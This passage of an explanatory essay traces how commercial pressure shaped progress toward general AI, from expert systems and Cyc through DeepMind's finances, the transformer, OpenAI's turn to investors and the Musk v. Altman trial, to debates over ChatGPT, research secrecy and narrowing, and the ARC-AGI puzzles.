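Public money also contributed to the boom, which Communications of the ACM calls a "government-funded AI bubble". The failures that embarrassed DARPA were its own projects. Some of the commercial technology survived, and companies kept selling rule-based software in the 1990s as "business rules". This suggests that buyers disliked the label and the promises more than the programs.

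The Cyc project is one test of whether the money would have done more for general AI if it had gone straight to general research. Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, started Cyc in the 1980s to give a computer the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. Lenat estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge by hand would take about 2,000 person-years, and that the system would then know enough to learn the rest by reading.

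Cyc began at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies. Haigh says Cyc had 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those figures seem too high, since Nilsson puts the whole consortium's staff at about 400 at its peak in 1985, and AI was only one part of its work. Cyc was unusually free from customer demands and had an unusually long time to produce results. It now has about 30 million rules, but it never became able to learn everything else on its own. Haigh suggests that a single consistent body of knowledge may have been impossible to write.

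Cyc is good evidence that aiming at general intelligence was not enough. It is weaker evidence about general research as a whole, because Cyc changed only the goal and kept the expert systems' method of having people write the rules.

The boom more likely crowded out neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Today's leading models are neural networks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes decades in which the field neglected them while industry went "all in" on expert systems.

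AI researchers did neglect neural networks, but the neglect began before expert systems. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an influential critique of simple neural networks in 1969, and the major AI textbooks of the following years dealt entirely with hand-written symbols and rules. Neural network research survived outside the leading AI departments, among psychologists, physicists and electrical engineers. In 1986, close to the height of the expert systems boom, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article on back-propagation, a method for working out how to adjust the connections in a network with several layers. Back-propagation became the basis for training later networks.

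They lacked computing power and data, as IBM's work on speech recognition shows. IBM began this work in the 1970s, hoping to create a new market for its large computers. Fred Jelinek's group gave up on explicit rules of grammar and had a computer learn from text which words tend to follow which. Much of the text came from about 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a large computer had to work overnight on each sentence.

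No likely amount of funding in the 1980s would have turned machines like that into general AI. Faster computers came mostly from other markets. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* says that the cheap computers that replaced expert systems also gave neural network researchers the computing power they needed. So the market for cheap computers, which ended demand for Lisp machines, probably did more for general AI than Lisp machines had.

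IBM's speech work also shows that a company can advance a general method while pursuing a narrow product. Work at Bell Labs shows this too. Researchers there began training neural networks in the mid-1980s to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read checks. Two of its creators, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, later led much of the research that brought neural networks back into wide use.

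A machine that reads digits is as narrow as one that configures computers. But the people who built the digit reader learned how to train a network on pictures, a method they could reuse on pictures of other things. Digital's engineers had mainly learned about VAX computers. For general AI, whether the lessons could be reused seems to have mattered more than whether the work had a customer.

On this evidence, products made the winter worse but were not its only cause. They probably delayed general AI, but by much less than the length of the winter. If more people had worked on neural networks, which remained a marginal subject until the 2010s, some of the later improvements might have come sooner. But Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ones. A longer boom in expert systems might have kept researchers writing rules.

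### Whether each step pays for the next

As the winter wore on, people who expected machines to match human intelligence drew opposite lessons about commerce.

The optimists expected commercial rewards to sustain progress all the way to general AI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, expected sales of simple cleaning and delivery robots to pay for developing more capable ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil saw market competition as the main force behind technical progress, and argued that progress speeds up because people use the results of each stage to build the next. He predicted a "runaway reaction" of machines improving themselves by 2045.

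Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued in a 1993 essay that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He expected a superhuman intelligence by 2030, after which progress would become "much more rapid" because machines would be driving it.

The complaints came mostly from people who had spent their careers in AI. McCarthy complained that specialised systems avoid the central problem. The builder of a medical program can decide in advance which facts matter, but nobody can do this in everyday life, and McCarthy thought a program would need to cope with that to reach human-level intelligence. Minsky told an audience in 2003 that AI had been brain-dead since the 1970s, and was especially scornful of students who spent years soldering small robots. He was attacking academic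 fashion more than companies, but he shared McCarthy's worry.

Ben Goertzel, who directed research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also chaired an institute devoted to artificial general intelligence. That institute's website contrasted the term with most mainstream AI work, which it described as concentrating on systems with "very specialized" abilities. In the 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress by the share of paid human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He argued that researchers should build a general system that people could teach to do any of those jobs, rather than automate them with one special-purpose system after another.

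Nilsson also made one of the clearest economic arguments for the optimists' view. In 2010 he wrote that the chance to replace expensive workers with cheaper machines would create a "strong and irresistible urge" to automate whatever people are paid to do. The two views are compatible, because companies may want a machine that can do every job and still find, each year, that automating one more job separately is more profitable.

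In 1961 Minsky wrote that a learning system needs a graded sequence of problems, each solvable with simple combinations of methods from the one before. Nilsson thought this was exactly right. Products can supply such a sequence, as the optimists expected, but only if builders carry the same system, or at least the same method, from one product to the next. Builders of expert systems instead started over for every new customer.

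Nilsson had guessed in 1995 that the field was about to turn back toward general programs, which would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. This fairly describes the AI agents of the 2020s, but they arrived more than two decades later than he expected.

### Companies that sold something narrow along the way

Several founders tried to put the optimists' theory into practice. Gary Hendrix had built programs at the research institute SRI that let people query a database in plain English, and in 1982 he founded Symantec to sell that ability. Either the technology or the market was not ready. The company later reorganised around security and antivirus software, which made it well known and kept it in business but ended its AI research.

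iRobot, which Brooks founded with his students, came closest to Moravec's plan. Brooks believed that robots should react directly to their surroundings, as insects do, without building a detailed model of the world first. Millions of iRobot vacuum cleaners were crossing floors by the early 2000s. It was a large and real market, but by 2010 it had not led to a robot that could do general housework. A vacuum cleaner sells well without being able to recognise a cup, and its buyers had little reason to pay for the ability.

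When its consortium began to break up in 1994, Cyc also became a business, moving into a private company that licensed its knowledge base to customers. The licences helped keep a general AI project going for decades, but they didn't get the system to learn for itself.

Goertzel's own attempt was Webmind, a company he co-founded in New York in 1997. It developed software for sorting documents and predicting financial markets while working on a general AI engine. Both kinds of work depended on the same investors, and the money ran out in 2001, after the crash in internet shares. The collapse shows how badly timing can hurt such a plan, because the products had about four years to earn enough to pay for the research before investors lost patience. It is weak evidence of whether the engine could have worked.

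Jeff Hawkins, who had made a fortune from the PalmPilot handheld computer, could afford to wait longer. According to the computer scientist Peter Kassan, US newspapers reported in March 2005 that Hawkins had founded a company, Numenta, to reach human-level AI by studying the brain. Numenta later sold software that spotted unusual behaviour in computer servers. Vicarious, another brain-inspired company, started in 2010 with money from wealthy technology investors and turned to industrial robots. Google's parent company bought it in 2022. Neither firm had Webmind's cash crisis, but both ended up selling products much narrower than what they had set out to build.

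## Laboratories sheltered from products, and OpenAI's turn to selling, 2010 to 2022

DeepMind started in London in 2010, the same year as Vicarious, and at first wealthy technology investors funded it too. Elon Musk put in $5 million, according to a report on AI business models by the journalist Brian Merchant. DeepMind never needed a narrow product to survive, because Google bought it in 2014 for about £400 million and kept funding it. By the end of 2015, researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook's FAIR and OpenAI could all work on general methods for good pay without having to sell anything. Within two years, OpenAI's founders had decided that they couldn't continue that way.

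### Who paid, and what they got for it

Google Brain began in 2011 as a project inside Google, funded by advertising profits. Its researchers chose many of their own problems and published freely, and Google got better speech recognition and translation in return. Facebook set up FAIR in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who had helped build the digit reader at Bell Labs. FAIR had a similar arrangement with its parent company, which cut the lab back in the 2020s.

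DeepMind's finances are easier to follow because it files accounts in Britain. The figures below are in millions of pounds. BNN Bloomberg reported the 2017 figures and most of the 2018 figures. The rest are in DeepMind's accounts for 2019, its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2021) and its accounts for 2021.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | – | −302 |
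| 2018 | 103 | 568 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | +44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | – | +102 |

DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion in the first three of these years. Google covered the losses with loans and in 2019 waived £1.1 billion of that debt. BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020) adds that the parent company promised to keep funding DeepMind for at least another year, having given a similar assurance the year before. Even this very patient funder formally committed only a year ahead.

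DeepMind's revenue also came from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its subsidiaries, which were DeepMind's only customers, according to TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021). Its work for them included reducing the electricity that Google's data centres used and making the Google Assistant's voice more natural, according to City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses*.

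DeepMind's move into profit in 2020 is weak evidence of a turn toward products. Its revenue tripled that year while its expenses rose by only 9%, so it can hardly have done three times as much work for Google. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* mentions a suspicion of creative accounting. Whatever the reason, the price a parent company pays its own subsidiary doesn't show what outside customers would pay for the research. DeepMind's expenses are a better guide to what Google was willing to spend.

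Much of that money went to staff, who cost DeepMind £473 million in 2019. Many leading researchers in the field earned £1 million or more a year. Scientists in Aghion and colleagues' model have to choose between freedom and higher pay, but Google offered a good deal of both, which only a very profitable company could do for long.

### AlphaGo, the transformer and AlphaFold

DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. A later version, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi only by playing against itself.

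In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. Biologists had worked on this problem for half a century. But AlphaFold does nothing else, so researchers without customers to serve evidently don't always build general systems.

The most important invention for general AI was the transformer, a neural network design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, published in June 2017. Nearly all of today's leading language models use it. The researchers were working on translation. Earlier translation networks usually read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, so they could not process the tenth word until they had processed the first nine.

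In a transformer, the network compares every word directly with every other. It computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update a word, it scores that word's query against each key:

score = q·k/√d

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. The network turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The updated word is the weighted average of the values. Suppose the word "it" scores 2 against "kettle" and 0 against "stove". If there are no other words, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the network treats "it" as mostly about the kettle.

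During training, the network can do this for all the words at once, which suits graphics chips (GPUs) that perform thousands of small calculations side by side. The largest model in the original paper trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, which many university departments could have afforded.

The transformer was developed for translation, which was already a Google product, so it resembles IBM's speech work, in which a narrow task led to a general method. Shelter from commercial pressure mattered because Google's researchers could publish the method without first having to earn money from it. OpenAI could then use it for free.

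In January 2018 OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman emailed Musk, another co-founder, a list of what he saw as the ten main results of the previous five years. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with Musk. The list gives a rough idea of where the important work came from. Three of the results came from DeepMind, three from graduate students, and one each from Google, Facebook, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. DeepMind had first shown one of its three, a program that learned to play Atari games, before Google bought the company.

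Brockman was arguing that OpenAI compared well with its rivals, so the list isn't neutral. It also omits the transformer, which was then seven months old. A funder who asked leading researchers in 2018 which recent invention to back might easily have missed the most important one.

### The chatbot that Google kept back

Google later built strong language models of its own, including LaMDA, a transformer trained on dialogue, which it announced in 2021. LaMDA could hold a conversation on almost any subject, but Google let the public try it only in small, controlled demonstrations. Google released a general chatbot in 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

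Merchant reports that Google held back partly because it feared public anxiety and bad press. It had some experience of both. Duplex, an earlier product that spoke in a lifelike voice, had caused a backlash. In 2020 Google had also pushed out Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In 2022 it fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said publicly that Google's chatbot might be sentient. Lemoine's case probably made releasing LaMDA look riskier, but Google had already held it back for a year by then.

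The other reason people often give is search advertising. Alphabet earned about $149 billion from search and related services in 2021, mostly by showing ads beside lists of links. A chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for ads and costs more to run.

An example with invented numbers shows why this would matter more to Google than to a newcomer. Suppose an ordinary search brings in 3 cents and costs 1 cent, while a chatbot's answer to the same question brings in 2.5 cents and costs 2. A newcomer would make half a cent on each question it answered, but Google's profit would fall from 2 cents to half a cent on each question that moved from search to its own chatbot. Google therefore waits until a newcomer starts taking the questions. It then launches a chatbot quickly, because its choice is now between half a cent and nothing.

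This is Arrow's argument about monopolists with a competitor added, and it fits what Google did before and after ChatGPT. But the search motive is harder to document than the fear of bad press, and it can't be the whole explanation. From 2020 Google could have sold other companies access to its language models, as OpenAI did, without putting a chatbot next to its search box, but it didn't start until 2023.

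Google's caution delayed a product much more than it delayed research. By the spring of 2022, Google had trained PaLM, a language model with three times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. But Google did give up revenue and what it would have learned from millions of users.

### OpenAI works out what it needs

OpenAI began partly as a response to Google's lead. In a May 2015 email that Merchant quotes, Sam Altman told Musk that if somebody was going to develop advanced AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they announced a nonprofit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

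The founders also announced $1 billion in funding, but most of it never arrived. OpenAI (2024) reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million in total from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk pushed to announce a larger figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending.

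In 2017, OpenAI had no customers, but it still lost research time and a leading researcher to a donor's product. Early that year, Musk asked it to help with Autopilot, the driver-assistance system of his car company, Tesla. Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues spent significant time on it, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), and Musk then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy.

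The founders' view of money changed quickly. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large computer clusters mattered less. In June 2017, on the day the transformer paper appeared, he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that until recently a large cluster had only let a laboratory run more experiments, so universities could still compete with Google, but that researchers could now combine hundreds of GPUs to run one experiment 100 times larger in about the same time.

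A month later Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and FAIR 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000, at a cost of $12 million for the hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run it for a year. OpenAI could afford that from donations. But he also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, up to a total of perhaps $10 billion for AGI. If $12 million a year triples every year, it passes $1 billion in the sixth year. (The tripling is an invented rate, since Sutskever gave none.)

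These forecasts deserve some caution, because Sutskever also expected in the same email that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. He was roughly right about the direction of spending but badly wrong about how soon some results would come.

Private notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017 complicate the argument that OpenAI needed billions. He put its needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI was not yet short of money, but all the donations it had reported by 2024 came to roughly $135 million, less than his upper limit for 2018 alone.

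Musk thought that charity would never cover the rest. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash so far, that famous supporters had given nothing, and that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw $10 billion. He also boasted that he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week. Brockman found much the same when he tried to raise money. In January 2018 he told Musk that people who believed in AGI had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

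### Investors first, customers later

By then the founders had agreed on a for-profit company and fallen out over who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of the board, and in September 2017 he registered a company for the purpose. When the others refused, he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would have provided a billion-dollar budget straight away, but the staff didn't want to work there. He left the board in February 2018, and that December he told his former colleagues that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

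Nine days before that email, Altman had written that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth. The restructuring was meant to pay for the next stage.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors, with the nonprofit in charge. It capped the first investors' profits at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The company could also offer employees a share of its future value. That mattered because, according to Brockman in 2018, OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay.

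OpenAI still had nothing to sell. That spring, Altman said he had no idea how it would make money. The audience laughed when he said investors had only a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return.

Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. It followed with $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Musk had already asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for access to 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI in 2017, as Sherwood News reports from the trial. Nadella later testified that Microsoft had backed a laboratory that nobody else was willing to fund.

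According to GeekWire, he also testified that Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. Some of the research Microsoft paid for at OpenAI therefore replaced research elsewhere. Microsoft accepted this because it expected a large return, which by early 2023 it projected at $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion.

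OpenAI released its first important commercial product, a programming interface to GPT-3, in June 2020. GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had in 2019. A customer's program sent the model text, the model continued it, and OpenAI charged by the amount of text. Customers could get a different kind of answer by changing the instruction or adding a few examples.

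OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Most people had no computers large enough to run the model. And OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it, which it couldn't do after giving the model away. In the announcement, OpenAI also called commercial products one of the best ways to ensure it had enough money to reach its goal.

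Unlike an expert system, the same GPT-3 model could serve a games company and a law firm, so any improvement to it could help both. For general AI, this is the most important difference between the two kinds of product.

Revenue nevertheless paid for very little in these years. Press reports put OpenAI's 2022 sales at about $28 million, when Microsoft had already committed $3 billion. In the formula for a laboratory's general research, F (outside funding) rose a great deal and R (revenue) hardly at all. The prospect of products attracted the money for computers well before the products earned much.

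Having investors also gave OpenAI a reason to care whether competitors could raise money. In October 2022, Altman proposed to the board that OpenAI release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI didn't release such a model until 2025. But customers were not the only reason OpenAI became less open. In the nonprofit's early days, Sutskever had told Musk that it would make sense to share less of the science as they got closer to building AI, and Musk had agreed.

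### Musk v. Altman

Much of this evidence is public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He accused them of betraying the charity he had given about $38 million, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The first phase of the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal.

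Other parts of the case continued. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, describes a second phase about competition law, OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk, and a mediator the judge appointed in July. When the commentary appeared, Musk had not yet filed his appeal.

The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and everyone who testified about that had an interest in the answer. Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion by the time of the trial. Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026) quotes a 2017 diary entry in which he wondered what would "take me to $1B". OpenAI also chose many of the emails it published.

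But although the two sides disagreed about control, they agreed on this point in their private messages. Musk was as sure as Brockman that donations would fall short, and he wrote so while he was trying to take the company over or compete with it. Their agreement shows what well-informed people believed, though none of them ever tested that belief by asking the world's richest donors and governments for $10 billion over ten years.

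### Could a patient funder have done the same?

OpenAI took its early steps in language models while it still relied on donations, publishing the first GPT model in June 2018 and GPT-2 in February 2019. As late as January 2018, Brockman had thought the most promising path was to have AI systems compete against one another in games, so the laboratory changed direction toward language without any customers to guide it.

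GPT-3 would probably have been affordable too. Outside estimates put its final training run at about $5 million at commercial prices. If final runs were then about a tenth of the cost of developing a model, as Denain and Wu found for OpenAI's research computing in 2024, developing GPT-3 cost around $50 million. That is a rough guess that leaves out salaries, but it is less than a tenth of what Google spent on DeepMind in 2019.

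Google had more patient money than OpenAI, as well as more chips and the inventors of the transformer, but OpenAI built GPT-3 first. This is a problem for the view that patient funding is what matters most. How Google used its computers may be part of the reason. In a 2017 email, Sutskever described DeepMind giving each researcher 50 GPUs to explore questions, an arrangement that suits many separate ideas better than one enormous experiment. OpenAI had fewer people and put a large share of its resources into a single bet. March's work on contests suggests it did so because a laboratory far behind a strong leader has more reason to gamble than one protecting a good position.

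Needing investors probably strengthened that habit, since a striking result is easier to show them than a long list of papers. But OpenAI's founders were already planning ever larger experiments in 2017, when donors funded the work. A patient funder who believed in scaling as firmly as the founders did could have helped them reach the same point by 2020, or perhaps a little sooner, without the two years of argument over the company's structure.

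OpenAI's lead in scale lasted about a year and a half, until Google's DeepMind announced a language model larger than GPT-3 at the end of 2021. Part of Google's effort may have been a response to GPT-3, so OpenAI's turn to investors could have saved the field somewhat more time than that. A few months after the announcement, DeepMind researchers showed that the large models of the day had been trained on too little text for their size. Other laboratories, including ones with products, used that finding.

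After GPT-3, OpenAI's costs grew beyond what almost any charity could fund. Altman said that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, had cost more than $100 million, equal to most of what the nonprofit ever raised. In 2017 Brockman had imagined OpenAI eventually becoming a government project, with question marks in place of a date. At the trial he testified that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, five times what Sutskever had once thought all the hardware for AGI would cost.

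## ChatGPT and the claim that it set general AI back, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview", and a million people signed up within five days. The model behind it was only a modest advance on what OpenAI already sold to programmers, so the release mattered mostly because of how others reacted. Some prominent researchers came to think the reaction did harm. One of them, François Chollet, estimated that it set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years.

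### Google's alarm

Within about three weeks of ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai was moving teams onto new AI products. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion in market value in a day.

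In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. Pichai said that pooling staff and computers would speed up progress. The merged laboratory's main project was Gemini, a family of general models first released in December 2023.

Brain and DeepMind had each been training their own large language models, so the merger ended some wasteful duplication. It also left Google with one leadership instead of two choosing its largest projects. But commercial alarm pushed Google's researchers toward a single general model that the company could put into many products, rather than toward separate AI features.

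### Laboratories stop publishing

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. A month earlier, according to the Washington Post, Google's research chief Jeff Dean had told staff that they could publish their work only after Google had turned it into products.

DeepMind later placed tighter limits on publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind researchers had to wait six months and get several colleagues' approval before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. OpenAI had built its language models on that paper, so Google had good commercial reasons for the change.

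The effect seems to show in the number of papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind.

### What Chollet said, and who agreed

Chollet made the claim in June 2024, while working at Google and launching a prize of more than $1 million for solving a set of puzzles he had designed. In his interview with Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he blamed the end of open publishing at the frontier and the rush into language models. He said progress was faster in 2015 or 2016, when perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

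Chollet made the remark in passing during a long conversation and did not explain how he got the number. People still repeat it. Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted it again in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

The two reasons, concentration on language models and secrecy about them, partly conflict. Chollet regarded language models as an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI. If that is right, concentrating on them wastes a great deal of effort, but keeping their details secret delays AGI very little, because those details would not help anyone build it. If language models do lead toward AGI, secrecy does more harm and concentration does less. Either could cause some delay, but it is hard to believe that both cause a large one.

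Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had also called language models an off-ramp in early 2023. He thought that a system trained mainly on text would never understand the physical world well enough to plan in it, and in 2024 he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models. He objected mostly to the concentration of research on one method. Meta was giving its own language models away at the time, and LeCun later left to start a company based on a different method.

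Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that, given the choice, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold, perhaps even curing cancer. AlphaFold is a specialised system, and he was describing a slower, more scientific route rather than a quicker one to AGI. His regret therefore differs from Chollet's, though people sometimes quote him as if the two agreed. He has also credited the commercial race with faster progress.

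Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor made nearly the opposite complaint in an August 2024 essay, *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. They argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had neglected products and were right to start building them. The essay listed five obstacles to doing so: cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface.

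Customers who want an agent to complete whole tasks need it to be reliable, and an AGI would need the same reliability. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99.8%, it will succeed 90% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing about usefulness, not about when AGI would arrive, but their argument undercuts the assumption that time spent on products slows progress toward AGI.

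### How much did secrecy cost?

Companies had begun to pull back from publishing before ChatGPT was released. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a similar pattern in funding. Industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020. That share then fell by 14%, to around 9.5%.

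Meanwhile, published papers became more open. Coakley and colleagues found that the proportion of experimental papers that shared their code and used open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. From 2018, papers with industry authors were often better documented than purely academic ones. One explanation they offer is that companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage.

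So Chollet was right about the frontier but not about the field as a whole. This matters because companies build most of the largest systems. The United Nations University reports that companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed basic facts about some of them, such as the amount of training data.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering, but kept its training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a model with similar abilities, so other researchers had waited about four months. It would take fifteen such delays in a row to add up to five years.

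That comparison is biased, because nobody outside a laboratory can count the ideas that are still secret. It also leaves out the people who might have combined an idea with their own if they had read about it sooner. Mike Knoop, who funded Chollet's prize, made this point in the same interview, saying that open sharing had produced the transformer and that keeping research closed is a bet that a few laboratories can do without everyone else. Still, secrets would have to last much longer than this one did to delay progress by years.

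### Did research become narrower?

The most detailed study of whether companies narrow AI research predates ChatGPT. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million scientific preprints posted up to August 2020. They then used software to sort the words in those papers' abstracts into 557 usable topics.

They measured diversity in several ways. One of them, the Rao-Stirling index, multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results:

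D = Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are two different topics' shares of the research, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, measured by how rarely they occur in the same paper. If a field has two topics at a distance of 1 and each has half the research, D is 0.5, counting the pair in both orders. If one topic grows to 90%, D falls to 0.18. D also falls if the two topics keep equal shares but become more alike.

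By this measure, AI research became much more varied after 2012, as neural networks spread to new uses, but stopped diversifying around 2017. When the three researchers compared random samples of 1,000 papers, the papers involving companies were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendations, advertising and the hardware for large neural networks. They did relatively little work on symbolic methods, evolutionary methods, health or ethics.

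The evidence is weaker when comparing individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how many papers each had published. Companies' research was narrower in 15 of 18 versions of the calculation, but the difference was statistically clear in only five. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including Stanford and MIT, which worked closely with companies.

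Companies could also have influenced what others studied. Papers involving a company averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers, and the ratio remained roughly two to one after adjusting for topic and year. This could mean companies set the agenda, or just that they did better work.

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined who was doing AI research, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated 2012 as a turning point because a neural network trained on graphics chips unexpectedly won a major image-recognition contest that year. They used conferences in other areas of computer science to help estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without that win.

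| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of this divide to unequal access to compute. In a 2023 follow-up in Science with Neil Thompson of MIT, they reported that almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Thompson told MIT Sloan that companies were pricing academics out.

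These figures describe who could afford the research, not how many ideas they tried, and the trend they show was well under way before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found a trend that began before ChatGPT. It compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers grew more alike at an almost constant rate over the decade. If anything, the decline in variety slowed slightly after 2021.

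If ChatGPT had suddenly drawn everyone to the same subject, the line should have become steeper. But the study covers all of computer science and counts papers rather than money. A thousand inexpensive papers on neglected methods could make research look varied on average even if nearly all the compute went to language models. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found unusually little joint work between universities and companies in AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, so the two may be increasingly working apart.

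There is decent evidence that AI research had narrowed and that companies contributed, but little evidence that ChatGPT started the narrowing. Whether the narrowing delayed AGI depends on how close language models could get to it, and Chollet had designed a test of that.

### The puzzles that were meant to resist language models

Chollet published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. For example, the first grid in each pair might contain several scattered shapes and the second only the largest of them. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require very little knowledge, and each is supposed to be new, so memorising the internet should not help.

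In June 2024, Chollet said average people had scored about 85%. The best specialised system he discussed, by Jack Cole, scored 35%. Cole had trained a small language model on millions of artificial puzzles and then trained it a little more on each test puzzle. Without that extra training, it would have scored 1 or 2%. Chollet took this as evidence that ordinary language models couldn't learn something new on the spot, which he considered an essential ability. He said he would change his mind if he saw many cases of them doing so.

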